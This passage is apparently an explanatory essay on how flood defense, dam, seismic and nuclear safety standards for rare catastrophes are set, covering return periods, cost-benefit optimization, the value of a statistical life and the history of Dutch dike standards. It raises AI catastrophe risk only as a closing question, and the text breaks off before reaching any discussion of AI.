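# Design standards for rare catastrophes in flood defense, dams, seismic codes and nuclear plants, and what they imply for AI risk

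## Return periods, design standards and the price of a statistical life

A design standard for a dike, dam, building or nuclear plant sets the most severe event the structure must withstand, which engineers call the design-basis event. Many standards cover events that a town might see once or twice in a lifetime, but some cover much rarer ones. The Netherlands long required parts of its coastal defenses to withstand a water level expected once in ten thousand years, and rules for large dams and reactors cover similarly rare events. Understanding these rules requires a little probability and a way to compare money with deaths.

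Hydrologists describe how rare a flood is by its annual exceedance probability, the chance that the water rises above a given level in any one year. The return period is one divided by that probability. A flood with an annual exceedance probability of 1 percent has a return period of 100 years, so it is called a "100-year flood", as in the US Geological Survey (USGS) explainer *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*. The name misleads people because the return period can't be used to predict how many years will pass before the next flood, so USGS has been moving to annual percentages. USGS's *Floods* gives the standard assumption that years are independent of each other, which means that after a 100-year flood this spring, the chance of another next year is still 1 percent.

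If each year is independent and has a probability p of an exceedance, the chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Over an 80-year life, the chance of at least one 10,000-year event is about 0.8 percent. For a 100-year flood, it is 55 percent. A 10,000-year event is remote for one person in one place, but less so for a country, since a hundred independent sites built to that standard would together average about one exceedance a century.

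### Exceeding a load and failing

The probability that water rises above a dike's design level can differ greatly from the probability that the dike breaks. *From probability of exceedance to probability of flooding*, a letter to the Dutch government from TAW, the country's advisory committee on water defenses, distinguishes the exceedance frequency of a high water level from the probability that an area floods. The exceedance frequency refers to a water level that one section of dike should withstand. An area floods if any of the works around it fails, so its probability of flooding depends on all of them.

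The Bureau of Reclamation, a US federal agency that owns and operates dams, defines risk in its *Governance and Guidelines* (2019) as the chance of a load, times the chance of failure under that load, times the consequences of failure. The second term matters because a dam or levee can breach before the water reaches the top, gates can jam, and operators can make mistakes.

A levee's annual failure probability can be much higher than the probability that water exceeds its design level. Suppose a town's levee has a 10,000-year design level and always fails above it, which contributes 1 in 10,000 a year. Suppose also that seepage gives the levee a 9 percent chance of failing when the water peaks between the 100-year and 10,000-year levels. Water peaks in that range with an annual probability of 0.0099, so seepage adds 0.0099 × 0.09, or about 0.0009. The total failure probability is about 1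 in 1,000 a year, ten times the exceedance probability of the design level. The failure probability can also be lower than the exceedance probability, because a levee with generous safety margins may hold against water well above its design level.

### Three ways to fix a standard

A rule-maker can require structures to withstand the worst event that seems physically possible. For dams, this event is the probable maximum flood, the largest flood engineers judge possible at a site. This approach is attractive because nobody has to say how many deaths are acceptable. But the design load comes without a probability, so nobody can say how much risk remains or how much safety the last meter of spillway added.

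Under a risk limit, the regulator instead sets a maximum chance of death, or a maximum frequency for disasters of a given size, and engineers must design to stay below it. The residual risk is explicit, at least on paper. Cost matters only if the regulator considered it when setting the limit.

The remaining approach balances cost against expected loss. The mathematician David van Dantzig developed it in 1956 to find the best dike height for South Holland, and *Economic Optimization*, a textbook chapter from the Dutch university TU Delft, gives the general form. If a failure would do damage D and has annual probability P, the expected loss is P × D per year. Economists count a future loss as smaller than the same loss today, discounting it at a yearly rate r, so expected losses that continue forever have a present value of P × D / r. Suppose a breach in the invented town would destroy $4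 billion of property. At a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 per year, the expected loss is $4 million a year, and at a discount rate of 3.5 percent its present value is about $114 million. A stronger levee lowers that figure but costs more to build. The optimum is the failure probability that minimizes the sum of the construction cost and the present value of expected losses. Beyond that point, another dollar spent on the levee prevents less than a dollar of expected damage.

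### Limits on individual and societal risk

Individual risk is the annual chance that the hazard kills one person at a given place. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* defines it as the probability of failure times the chance of death given failure. Someone on the lowest street of the invented town has a 10 percent chance of drowning in a breach, so their individual risk is 1/1,000 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000 a year. Limits in various fields range from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million a year. By TU Delft's calculation, a constant extra risk of 1 in 10,000 a year shortens life expectancy by about 117 days, and 1 in a million shortens it by about a day.

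An individual limit protects even the person in the lowest street, but it doesn't account for how many people are at risk. TU Delft illustrates this with a car that has a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of killing someone through a technical fault. If the maker sells 1,000 cars, the country can expect one death a century. With 10 million on the road, it can expect 100 deaths a year, although the risk to each driver is the same.

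Societal risk relates the number of deaths in one event to how often such events happen, which the individual risk figure leaves out. Engineers plot it as an F-N curve, with the number of deaths N on the horizontal axis and the annual frequency F of events that kill N or more people on the vertical axis. To build the curve, they list every accident scenario with its frequency and death toll, then add up the frequencies starting from the deadliest. Suppose half of all breaches in the invented town happen at night and kill 800 people, and half happen by day and kill 200, for an average of 500 deaths per breach. The curve then shows a frequency of 1 in 2,000 a year for 800 or more deaths and 1 in 1,000 a year for 200 or more.

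A regulator can draw a limit line on the same graph, usually of the form F = C / N^α, and require the curve to stay below it. The constant C sets the height of the line, and the exponent α sets its steepness on logarithmic axes. A steeper line reflects a greater aversion to large disasters. Suppose a line allows accidents with ten or more deaths once in 10,000 years. At a slope of one, it allows accidents with 1,000 or more deaths once in a million years, because accidents with a hundred times the deaths must be a hundred times rarer. TU Delft calls such a line risk neutral. At a slope of two, they must be ten thousand times rarer, or once in 100 million years. The Dutch criterion for chemical plants and similar installations has a slope of two.

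The usual argument for a steep limit line is that the public reacts more strongly when many people die at once. The Bureau of Reclamation notes that more than 100 people may die on American roads in a day with little notice, while an airliner crash with the same toll is international news. Economists call this preference catastrophe aversion. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines it as preferring the less spread-out of two distributions of deaths with the same expected number. A steep line is evidence that a regulator endorsed that preference, but weaker evidence of how much anyone will pay, since the line is the same whether compliance costs a million dollars or a billion.

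Rule-makers can combine these criteria and apply whichever is strictest. In a TU Delft worked example for Dutch flood areas, the individual limit is strictest where a flood would kill fewer than about ten people, and the steep societal limit is strictest where it would kill many.

### What a statistical life costs

To weigh the cost of protection against losses that include deaths, analysts need a money value for reducing the risk of death. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the sum a population would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to cut their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death, so the VSL is $14.2 million. This is the current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical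 Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the rise reflects inflation and growth in real incomes.

The price of a statistical life is not the price of any particular person, and people will spend far more to rescue a trapped miner whose name they know. The evidence for it comes from ordinary trade-offs. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) notes that safety weighs in many private decisions, including which job to take and which products to buy. When a dangerous job pays slightly more than a similar safe one, economists can measure the difference in pay.

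VSL describes what people would pay. The cost per statistical life saved describes what a particular measure does cost, and comparing the two is the main way to judge whether a safety rule is expensive. Let a measure cost C today and lower the annual failure probability by Δp. If a failure would kill N people and do damage D, the measure prevents Δp × N expected deaths and Δp × D of expected damage each year. The avoided damage is a saving, so it comes off the cost. Discounting both streams at r gives

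cost per statistical life saved = (C − Δp × D / r) ÷ (Δp × N / r)

for a measure that lasts indefinitely. (A life of 80 years instead would shrink both streams by only about 6 percent at a discount rate of 3.5 percent.)

In the town described earlier, a breach would kill 500 people on average and destroy $4 billion of property. Stopping the seepage costs $200 million and cuts the failure probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Raising and widening the levee costs another $200 million and cuts it again, to 1 in 100,000.

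| | Stopping the seepage | Raising and widening |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in annual failure probability | 0.0009 | 0.00009 |
| Expected deaths avoided per year | 0.45 | 0.045 |
| Deaths avoided, discounted at 3.5% | 12.9 | 1.29 |
| Property damage avoided, discounted at 3.5% | $103 million | $10 million |
| Net cost | $97 million | $190 million |
| Cost per statistical life saved | $7.6 million | $148 million |

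Stopping the seepage costs well under the American VSL per life saved, while raising the levee costs about ten times the VSL, even though the town, the flood and the price of the works are the same in both columns. Each tenfold cut in probability prevents a tenth as many deaths as the one before, so the cost per life climbs steeply as standards approach very rare events, unless the works also get ten times cheaper. Assuming equal prices may understate the cost of raising the levee, since the Bureau of Reclamation warns that costs rise dramatically with each order of magnitude.

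The property figures matter just as much. Without the deduction for avoided damage, stopping the seepage would cost $15.6 million per life, more than the VSL. If a breach would destroy $8 billion instead of $4 billion, the avoided damage alone would exceed the $200 million bill, before counting any lives saved. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can therefore justify a very strict standard in a rich, low-lying city, without any special concern for mass death.

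The cost per life saved depends on the rate used to discount future deaths. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), discounts costs at 3.5 percent a year but health and safety benefits at an effective 1.5 percent. It reasons that people value safety more as they grow richer, so the value of preventing a death rises by about 2 percent a year, which offsets most of the discount. Applying these rates to the town lowers the cost per life to $3.2 million for the seepage works and $63 million for raising the levee.

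### ALARP and gross disproportion

British safety law combines a limit on risk with a weighing of costs. Some risks are intolerable almost whatever the benefit, and some are so small that regulators seldom press for further reductions. Whoever creates a risk between these extremes must reduce it until it is as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that, under this judgment, a company must adopt a safety measure unless the sacrifice in money, time and trouble is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A company may therefore have to adopt a measure whose costs exceed its benefits.

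Courts have not fixed how far costs may exceed benefits, and HSE has no formula for this. Its nuclear inspectors started from rules of thumb that date from a 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. Costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public. The comparison uses net cost, as in the formula above. HSE's guidance for hazardous installations, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, subtracts a company's own savings, such as lower plant replacement costs, from what it spends.

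If we apply the test to the town and keep the American VSL for convenience, it plainly requires stopping the seepage. Raising the levee costs 10.4 times its benefit in lives at a 3.5 percent discount rate, which is just above even the highest factor. At the 1.5 percent rate HSE uses for safety benefits, the ratio is about 4.5, and the duty to raise it depends on whether the inspector considers the risk high or low.

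HSE settles the great majority of cases by comparison with recognized good practice and reserves formal cost-benefit analysis for complex or high-hazard ones. This makes it harder to infer a price of life from British rules. A measure that costs five times the VSL per death prevented might reflect special concern about disasters, but it might also reflect a legal test that favors safety even when only one worker is at risk, or an industry habit that nobody has ever costed.

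The gross disproportion test is under review. In 2011, a judge in the UK's highest court called it an "unjustified gloss" on the statute, as Nail (2025) recalls in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*. In November 2025, a government taskforce on nuclear regulation proposed replacing it with a test of plain proportionality. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promised to define gross disproportion in legislation for the nuclear industry by the end of 2026. In September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some of the wider program's clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late.

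Do rules like these show what societies will pay to prevent rare events that kill many people at once? If so, does that willingness extend to preventing a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence?

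## How the Dutch calculated a one-in-ten-thousand-year dike

The Dutch ten-thousand-year standard came out of the flood of 1 February 1953, when a severe North Sea windstorm coincided with a high spring tide. The sea rose 6 meters above its mean level in places. It broke through dikes in the southwestern Netherlands at 67 points, covered about 150,000 hectares and killed 1,836 people. Van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, put the economic loss at 1.5 to 2 billion guilders. Bos and Zwaneveld (2017), in *Cost-benefit analysis for flood risk management and water governance in the Netherlands*, recount how a skipper kept the water out of Rotterdam, Delft, Gouda and The Hague by maneuvering his ship into a dike in the lowest and most crowded part of the country.

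The government quickly appointed a committee of hydraulic engineers, now known as the first Delta Committee. It advised closing four of the six sea arms in the southwest with dams. The entrances to the ports of Rotterdam and Antwerp had to stay open to ships, so the dikes along them had to be raised. In October 1953 the director of the Hydraulic Laboratory in Delft asked the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam how high they should be, and van Dantzig had a provisional answer by December. The most important case was Central Holland, the area between Amsterdam, Rotterdam, The Hague and Utrecht. It is a "dike ring", an area protected by an unbroken loop of dikes, dunes and high ground.

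### From the highest known flood to a probability

Dutch engineers had traditionally built dikes to hold back the highest water on record at the site. In 1939 the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder put a probability in place of the record. He counted how often high tides at Hook of Holland, where the shipping channel to Rotterdam meets the sea, had exceeded each level between 1888 and 1937. On a logarithmic scale the counts fell close to a straight line, so the annual exceedance probability p of a water level h has the form

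p(h) = c × e^(−αh)

where c and α are constants. Each extra centimeter of height cuts the probability by the same percentage, and α measures how fast. Nothing in the record pointed to an upper limit, so the sea has some chance of topping any dike.

A 10,000-year level lies far beyond the range of fifty years of tides. Van Dantzig conceded that nobody had grounds to assume the line would hold in the long run, but there were no reliable data from before 1888. The highest floods also tended to lie above the line, which hinted that it was too optimistic. His colleagues found that storms that had followed one particular band of latitude had a line of their own. Halving the probability took 25 extra centimeters of water for this dangerous group, compared with 21 for all storms together. Going from a 100-year to a 10,000-year level takes between six and seven halvings, so this revision adds about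 27 centimeters to the dike.

### Where another meter stops paying

Van Dantzig greatly simplified the rest of the problem. He gave the whole ring one height, defined as the water level at which the dike may break. He assumed that water below that level causes no loss and that water above it destroys everything of value in the polder (the low-lying land inside the ring), worth V in total.

Suppose the present dike has an annual flood probability P₀ and the builders add X meters. The probability falls to P = P₀ × e^(−αX). The work costs a fixed sum to get started plus k guilders for each meter. As before, the expected losses have a present value of P × V / r, where r is the discount rate, so the total to minimize is

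fixed cost + k × X + P₀ × e^(−αX) × V / r

One more meter always costs k. It lowers the discounted expected loss by α × P × V / r, which is a large sum when the dike is low and a small one when it is already high. The best height is the one at which these two amounts are equal. Solving for P gives

optimal annual probability = r × k / (α × V)

Engineers find it more natural to think in factors of ten than in values of α. Cutting the probability tenfold takes ln 10 / α meters of dike, where ln 10, the natural logarithm of 10, is about 2.3. Ignoring the fixed cost for now, that much dike costs C = k × ln 10 / α. Substituting C for k gives

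optimal annual probability = r × C / (ln 10 × V)

So the optimum depends on the discount rate, the price of a tenfold improvement, and the damage. The optimal probability halves if the damage doubles, and doubles if dikes cost twice as much. The starting height doesn't affect the optimum, so a neglected dike needs more work than a good one but should end up equally safe.

Van Dantzig then accounted for two changes over time. The Netherlands is slowly sinking relative to the sea. He roughly estimated that the dikes lose 0.7 meters of height against sea level each century, including their own settling, and he assumed that later generations would periodically restore the lost height. The value of the property behind the dikes also grows with the economy, so he subtracted the growth rate from the interest rate. With 4 percent interest and 2 percent growth, the reduced rate was 2 percent.

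### Pricing lives and guessing constants

Deaths were hard to include in V. Van Dantzig first looked at what the Dutch state already spent to save lives, for example by abolishing unguarded railway crossings or preventing factory accidents. The amount spent per life varied enormously. It was very large in a few cases that caught the public imagination, while elsewhere the state refused to spend small amounts that would have saved many people. He decided that averaging these amounts would not show what the state ought to pay. The same variation is a problem for anyone trying to infer a society's values from its safety spending.

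Van Dantzig and his colleague J. Kriens tried other ways to value a life. Lifetime earnings minus consumption came out negative for elderly people and for nearly all women. Senior civil servants who traveled by air were insured for the equivalent of about €45,000, and Bos and Zwaneveld report that at this price the deaths of 1953 would have justified only 3 more centimeters of dike. In the end van Dantzig doubled the estimate of material damage to account for the deaths. For the 1953 flood this amounts to about a million guilders (€450,000) per death, which he thought far too high for a general norm. But the doubling also had to cover cultural losses and the shock and disorganization that follow a disaster. He acknowledged that the factor of two was more or less arbitrary and that the choice belonged to the responsible authorities.

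Doubling V halves the optimal flood probability, but by the committee's later figures that requires a dike only 23 centimeters higher.

Most of the other constants were doubtful too, so Van Dantzig took the least favorable realistic value of each. This gave a height of 6.73 meters at Hook of Holland, where he put the existing level at 4.25 meters. He thought it too pessimistic to assume that all the constants would turn out badly at once, and settled on roughly 6 meters. The interest rate bothered him most, because he found it hard to see why the safety of later generations should depend on the rate that happened to prevail in the year of the calculation.

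Later work supports leaning toward the safe side. In *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* (2006), Carel Eijgenraam, an economist at the Dutch government's economic policy bureau, calculated the cost of a wrong guess for a polder near Rotterdam. If the builders plan for water to rise 76 centimeters a century and it rises only 22, the dike is higher than it needed to be, but the combined cost of dikes and expected floods is only 6 percent higher than with perfect foresight. Prins, van der Ploeg and van den Bremer (2025), in *Optimal Flood Protection in an Uncertain World*, found that uncertainty about sea level and about flood damage always raises the optimal level of protection, although the sea-level effect stays small for several decades.

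### How 1 in 125,000 became 1 in 10,000

The Delta Committee's final calculation, as set out in TU Delft's *Optimization Example*, used damage of 24.2 billion guilders, a reduced interest rate of 1.5 percent and a cost of 40.1 million guilders for each meter added to the dikes. Cutting the flood probability tenfold required raising the dikes by 76 centimeters, so the cost of that cut, C, was about 30 million guilders. The formula gives an optimal flood probability of about 8 in a million a year, or 1 in 125,000, and a dike height of 5.83 meters.

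The 1958 law instead set a design level of 5.00 meters at Hook of Holland, which has an annual exceedance probability of 1 in 10,000. This looks like a poor bargain on the committee's own figures. Another 83 centimeters would have cost about 33 million guilders and, assuming the dike fails whenever the water exceeds its design level, cut the discounted expected loss from about 160 million guilders to 13 million.

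The two probabilities differ partly because they describe different events. Eijgenraam reports that the committee guessed flooding to be 12.5 times less likely than water above the design level, because a sound dike would survive some overflow. If the guess had been right, the legal standard of 1 in 10,000 would have meant a 1 in 125,000 chance of flooding, which was van Dantzig's optimum.

When engineers began to calculate real flood probabilities half a century later, they found them on average two to five times higher than the legal standards implied. One important reason was piping, in which water seeps under a dike and carries away the sand beneath it. The committee had intended Central Holland's chance of flooding to be well below the legal standard, so if the region was typical, its actual chance was some 25 to 60 times what the committee had intended.

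So cost-benefit analysis produced the ten-thousand-year dike only in a loose sense. Eijgenraam describes van Dantzig's result as one of the arguments for the 1958 standard and "not the most important one", and TU Delft attributes the choice to later political discussion. Van Dantzig was greatly disappointed with the standard and thought it clearly too low. The standards for the other coastal areas had even less economic basis, because the committee scaled them from Central Holland's by comparing potential damage, without considering what protection would cost in each place.

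### Why the probability should fall over time

Van Dantzig's method has a flaw, which Eijgenraam found fifty years later while working on a plan to make the Rhine dikes safer. In van Dantzig's scheme, each later upgrade returns the dike to the same exceedance probability. But if the economy grows, the same dike protects more property every year, so an improvement that was not quite worth its construction cost in 1960 may be well worth the same cost in 1990. Van Dantzig did allow for growth, but he accounted for all of it in the first upgrade. If his successors had reapplied his formula at the second upgrade, they would have reached a different answer from the one he had planned.

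Eijgenraam's solution controls the expected annual loss, P × V, where P is the annual probability of a flood and V is the damage it would cause. Rising water and sinking land increase P, and economic growth increases V. The same percentage increase in either raises the expected loss equally.

Every project to raise a dike has large costs that don't depend on the size of the raise, so it is cheaper to build in big steps and wait between them. Without those fixed costs, the builders could add a few millimeters every year and hold the expected loss constant. Instead, the expected loss rises during each wait until it reaches a ceiling, and a new project lowers it to a floor. Eijgenraam compares this to restocking a warehouse, where the owner lets supplies run down to a reorder level and then orders a full load.

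The ceiling follows from the rule that a project is due when the drop in expected loss in its first year equals a year's interest on its cost. The more familiar test, whether total discounted benefits exceed costs, is too weak here. Because the benefits grow every year, a dike project can pass that test decades before the best time to build.

On a graph, the flood probability over time looks like the edge of a saw. It climbs slowly as the water rises, drops sharply with each upgrade, and climbs again. The whole saw also slopes downward, because a constant expected loss on growing property requires a shrinking probability. At 2 percent growth the target probability halves about every 35 years. (Dikes become more expensive as they get taller, which slows the decline somewhat.)

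*Optimal strategies for flood prevention* (Eijgenraam, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2017) later proved that a repeating pattern of this kind is the best possible strategy for a single uniform dike, and gave an explicit formula for it.

With van Dantzig's pessimistic 1956 inputs, the correction barely changes the first upgrade, from 2.44 meters to 2.36, but it makes later upgrades much larger. Van Dantzig would have added 75 centimeters every 75 years, just enough to replace the lost height, while the corrected solution adds 129 centimeters every 73 years. The acceptable flood probability in 1953 ranges from 1 in 4,150 just before an upgrade to 1 in 120,000 just after. Eijgenraam concluded that the legal standard of 1 in 10,000 looked very low, though it lies inside that range. A stronger objection is that the standard stayed the same while the Dutch economy grew about 3.8 percent a year.

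### A middle value for the law

A legal standard has to be a single number, but the saw-tooth moves between a ceiling and a floor. If the law sets the standard at the ceiling, the authorities start planning a new dike on the day it should already be finished. If the law sets it at the floor, every dike violates the standard within a year of its completion.

Eijgenraam proposes a value in between, which he calls the middle probability. Eijgenraam, Kind, Bak and colleagues (2014) define it in *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding*. They subtract the expected loss just after an upgrade from the expected loss just before it, divide by the difference between the natural logarithms of the two losses, and then divide the result by the damage V.

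This average leads back to the simple formula. At the right moment to build, the fall in expected loss equals r × C, the annual interest on the project. If the project cuts the expected loss tenfold, the logarithms of the loss before and after differ by ln 10. The average is therefore r × C / ln 10, and dividing by V gives r × C / (ln 10 × V). But C must now include the fixed costs, since they help determine when a project is worth starting.

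The middle probability has practical advantages as a legal standard. Kind notes in *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* that a dike's flood probability takes about 20 years to rise from the middle value to the ceiling, about as long as large Dutch flood projects take to plan and build. The middle value also depends mainly on average cost, while the ceiling and floor depend heavily on how costs divide into fixed and variable parts, which engineers find hard to estimate. The speed of sea-level rise barely changes the middle value, so faster rise calls for more frequent upgrades but nearly the same standard.

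The drawback is that dikes will, by design, fail to meet the standard for years at a time, because it serves as a signal to start planning. Kind notes that most of the Dutch public reads the legal number as the highest flood probability the government will tolerate, so politicians would have to explain why dikes don't meet it.

### The formula applied near Rotterdam

Kind's study, published in 2014, supplies the numbers to try all this on a real place. His model follows each stretch of dike for 300 years and searches for the upgrades that minimize the discounted sum of construction costs and expected damage. Three equations do most of the work:

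P(t) = P(0) × e^(αηt − α(H(t) − H(0)))

V(t) = V(0) × e^(γt + ψηt + ζ(H(t) − H(0)))

I = (f + b × u) × e^(λ(u + W))

The flood probability P rises with the relative water level, which goes up η centimeters a year, and falls as the dike height H increases. The damage V grows with the economy at rate γ. It also increases with the water level and the dike height, since a higher dike can let in deeper water when it breaks; ψ and ζ set the strength of these effects. An upgrade of u centimeters costs I, which includes a fixed part f and a part b for each centimeter. Both parts increase as earlier upgrades W accumulate, at a rate set by λ.

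Dike ring 14-3 is the part of Central Holland near Rotterdam. Kind projects flood damage of €75.1 billion there in 2050 and puts the cost of a tenfold cut in flood probability at €348 million. The Dutch government prescribed a discount rate of 5.5 percent. The simple formula gives

0.055 × €348 million / (2.303 × €75.1 billion) = 0.00011

or about 1 in 9,000 a year. The saw-tooth around this value is easy to work out. Interest on the project is €19.1 million a year, and a tenfold cut removes nine-tenths of the expected loss, so the upgrade is due when the expected loss reaches €21.3 million. That corresponds to a flood probability of about 1 in 3,500, which the new dike would lower to 1 in 35,000.

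Kind's full model gives 1 in 13,700 for the same area, about one and a half times as strict. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. When Kind and his colleagues varied all the inputs at once in 10,000 random draws, the upper end of the 80 percent range for an area's optimal return period was on average five times the lower end.

Kind also fitted a rule of thumb to his results, in which the optimal return period in years is about 38 times the ratio of damage to the cost of a tenfold cut in flood probability. Inverting the simple formula gives nearly the same rule, with a multiplier of ln 10 / 0.055, or about 42.

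| Dike ring | Damage in 2050 | Cost of tenfold cut | Simple formula | Kind's rule of thumb | Kind's full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-3, near Rotterdam | €75.1 billion | €348 million | 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 8,200 | 1 in 13,700 |
| 43, Betuwe | €70.8 billion | €850 million | 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 2,700 |
| 50, Zutphen | €6.6 billion | €35 million | 1 in 7,900 | 1 in 7,200 | 1 in 8,700 |

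The match between 38 and 42 only illustrates where the rule comes from. Kind's number summarizes 73 results from a much more complex model, and the multiplier in individual areas ranges from about 17 to just over 70.

The table also shows that a stricter standard doesn't necessarily mean a flood would do more damage. A flood in the Betuwe, a long polder between branches of the great rivers, would do more than ten times the damage of one in the town of Zutphen, yet Zutphen warrants the stricter standard because its dikes are so cheap to improve. The most extreme case in Kind's data is part of the Gelderse Vallei, in the center of the country, where a tenfold cut in flood probability costs €14 million, a flood would do €58 billion in damage, and the optimal standard is 1 in 159,600.

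The result depends on the discount rate as much as van Dantzig feared. Lowering the rate from 5.5 to 4 percent changes the simple formula's result for the Rotterdam area from 1 in 9,000 to about 1 in 12,400.

The value of life now matters even more. Instead of van Dantzig's factor of two, Kind used a survey of Dutch households that valued a statistical life at about €7 million in the context of floods. A flood in ring 14-3 would kill an estimated 3,131 people, and at that value their deaths make up about 60 percent of the total damage. Without the deaths, the simple formula would give a standard of only about 1 in 3,500.

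## The Dutch flood standards of 2017

By the early 2000s the Dutch population had almost doubled since the 1953 flood and the economy had grown fivefold, but the legal standards had barely changed. They still specified the yearly probability that water would exceed the level the dikes were designed for, from 1 in 10,000 in the west to 1 in 1,250 along most of the Rhine and Meuse. Kind traces the river figure to a committee that reported in 1993. Earlier dike works had damaged the river landscape, so the committee analyzed two options, 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,250, and nothing stricter. In 1995 the rivers rose to the tops of the dikes. The authorities evacuated more than 250,000 people, but the dikes held.

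### Ten times stricter everywhere, or three regions

In 2008 a second Delta Committee, which the government had appointed to prepare the country for climate change, advised making every standard at least ten times stricter, mainly because much more now stood behind the dikes. By the simple formula for the optimal flood probability, a fivefold increase in potential damage justifies a standard five times stricter, provided the old standard was right when it was set and raising dikes costs no more than it did then. But the committee didn't compare the costs and benefits of its advice, which would have required about €11.5 billion of dike works.

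The water ministry had already ordered a cost-benefit study of every dike ring. *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* reports that the study supported stricter standards in only three regions: parts of the Rhine and Meuse valleys, the south of the Flevoland polder (where the city of Almere is growing fast), and some dike rings near Rotterdam. Works there would cost €3.7 billion, €7.8 billion less than the committee's plan.

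The researchers calculated each project's first-year return by dividing the expected losses it would avoid that year, including a monetary value for deaths, by its cost. In the three regions, the return was at least 5.5 percent, the government's discount rate. Elsewhere it averaged 1 percent, so they advised postponing those projects.

At a return of 1 percent, the works would cost roughly €110 million per death prevented, if deaths made up 30 percent of the avoided losses and each was valued at the study's €7 million. Interest at 5.5 percent on €7.8 billion is €429 million a year, while the works would avoid about €78 million a year in expected losses, including between three and four deaths. Subtracting the avoided losses other than deaths from the interest leaves about €374 million a year as the cost of preventing those deaths. The government declined to spend the money, which gives a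 rough upper limit on what it would pay at the time to make another flood like the one in 1953 less likely.

The €3.7 billion program looked far better. If the dikes just met the old legal standards, expected flood damage would be about €300 million a year in 2017 and €600 million in 2050. The program would cut both figures by two-thirds and prevent about €10 billion in damage over 33 years, before discounting. This estimate probably understates the benefit, because real flood probabilities were higher than those standards allowed.

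### Valuing deaths and ruin

The €7 million value of a statistical life (VSL) came from choice experiments. Researchers at the Free University in Amsterdam asked people in flood-prone areas to choose between levels of protection at different prices. The answers also implied values of €100,000 for a serious injury and €2,500 for each evacuee's stress and inconvenience. *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* puts the flood VSL slightly lower, at about €6 million, and compares it with €2.5 million for road safety.

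The Dutch seem willing to pay more than twice as much to prevent a death in a flood as a death on the road. The researchers' explanation is that people have no direct control over dikes and regard flood protection as the government's job, though catastrophe aversion might also play a role. To isolate its effect, a survey would have to keep the hazard the same and vary only how many people die together.

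The higher value matters most where a flood would kill many people. In dike ring 14-3 near Rotterdam, replacing €7 million with the road figure would lower total damage by 39 percent and weaken Kind's optimal standard from 1 in 13,700 to about 1 in 8,300. In a typical area, intangible losses are only about 30 percent of the damage, so the same change would weaken the optimal standard by at most a fifth.

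Kind also added 8 percent to the material damage because most households cannot cope with losing their whole home. He assumed that a flood halves a household's consumption and that the government compensates three-quarters of the loss, which leaves consumption 12.5 percent lower. He then used a standard utility function in which each euro matters more to people who have less (relative risk aversion of 4). Under this function, losing 12.5 percent of consumption hurts as much as losing 16.4 percent would if every euro counted the same. The difference, 3.9 percent of consumption, is about 8 percent of the 50 percent loss before compensation.

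This premium is very sensitive to compensation. If the government compensated only half the loss, the premium would be 41 percent. With no compensation, the same function gives 367 percent, so material damage would count for almost five times its money value. No law requires the Dutch government to pay flood victims a set amount. Kind based the 75 percent figure on smaller disasters, and the full study included an appeal to the government to accept responsibility for compensation if it used the results.

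Economists call this risk aversion. It concerns a flood's effect on one household's budget and would be just as large if none of the neighbors were flooded, which distinguishes it from catastrophe aversion.

All these inputs are uncertain, most of all the damage a flood would do in 2050. In Kind's random draws, the 80 percent range for an area's optimal standard typically spans a factor of five and the 90 percent range a factor of ten, which is as large as the increase that the second Delta Committee wanted. The areas' relative positions are much more stable, so the study is better evidence of where to spend money than of the exact standard for any one place.

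### Over-protected coasts and under-protected rivers

Kind's optimal standards form nearly the reverse of the old legal pattern.

| Area | Legal standard before 2017 | Kind's optimum for 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Kromme Rijn, along the Rhine | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 41,800 |
| Bommelerwaard, along the Waal | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 7,500 |
| Southwestern Flevoland | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 9,200 |
| Eastern Voorne-Putten, near Rotterdam | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 9,300 |
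| Coast of South Holland | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,300 |
| Northern part of North Holland | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Texel, an island in the north | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 300 |
| Western Zeelandic Flanders, in the southwest | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 200 |

Flood damage depends on how deep the water gets. A breach along the great rivers can leave water 4 to 5 meters deep, while most coastal floods would be shallower and cover less ground. Planners had instead assumed that the lowest land would suffer most, so they gave the strictest standards to areas far below sea level.

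The old standards refer to water levels and Kind's to flooding, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable. Because river dikes are especially prone to piping, the river areas were even less protected than the table suggests. Some coastal areas may also have been less over-protected than it suggests.

The study met resistance. Some participants, including the second Delta Committee, argued that new standards shouldn't rely heavily on technical calculations, and others wanted the risk of death to be the main criterion. Three of the researchers spent much of their time explaining the results to engineers and officials. In April 2012 parliament unanimously asked for new standards, naming the three regions and requiring that a cost-benefit analysis justify any improvement. The next month the state secretary agreed that a general tenfold increase was unnecessary, and in November the chairman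 of the second Delta Committee accepted this too.

### From water levels to flood probabilities

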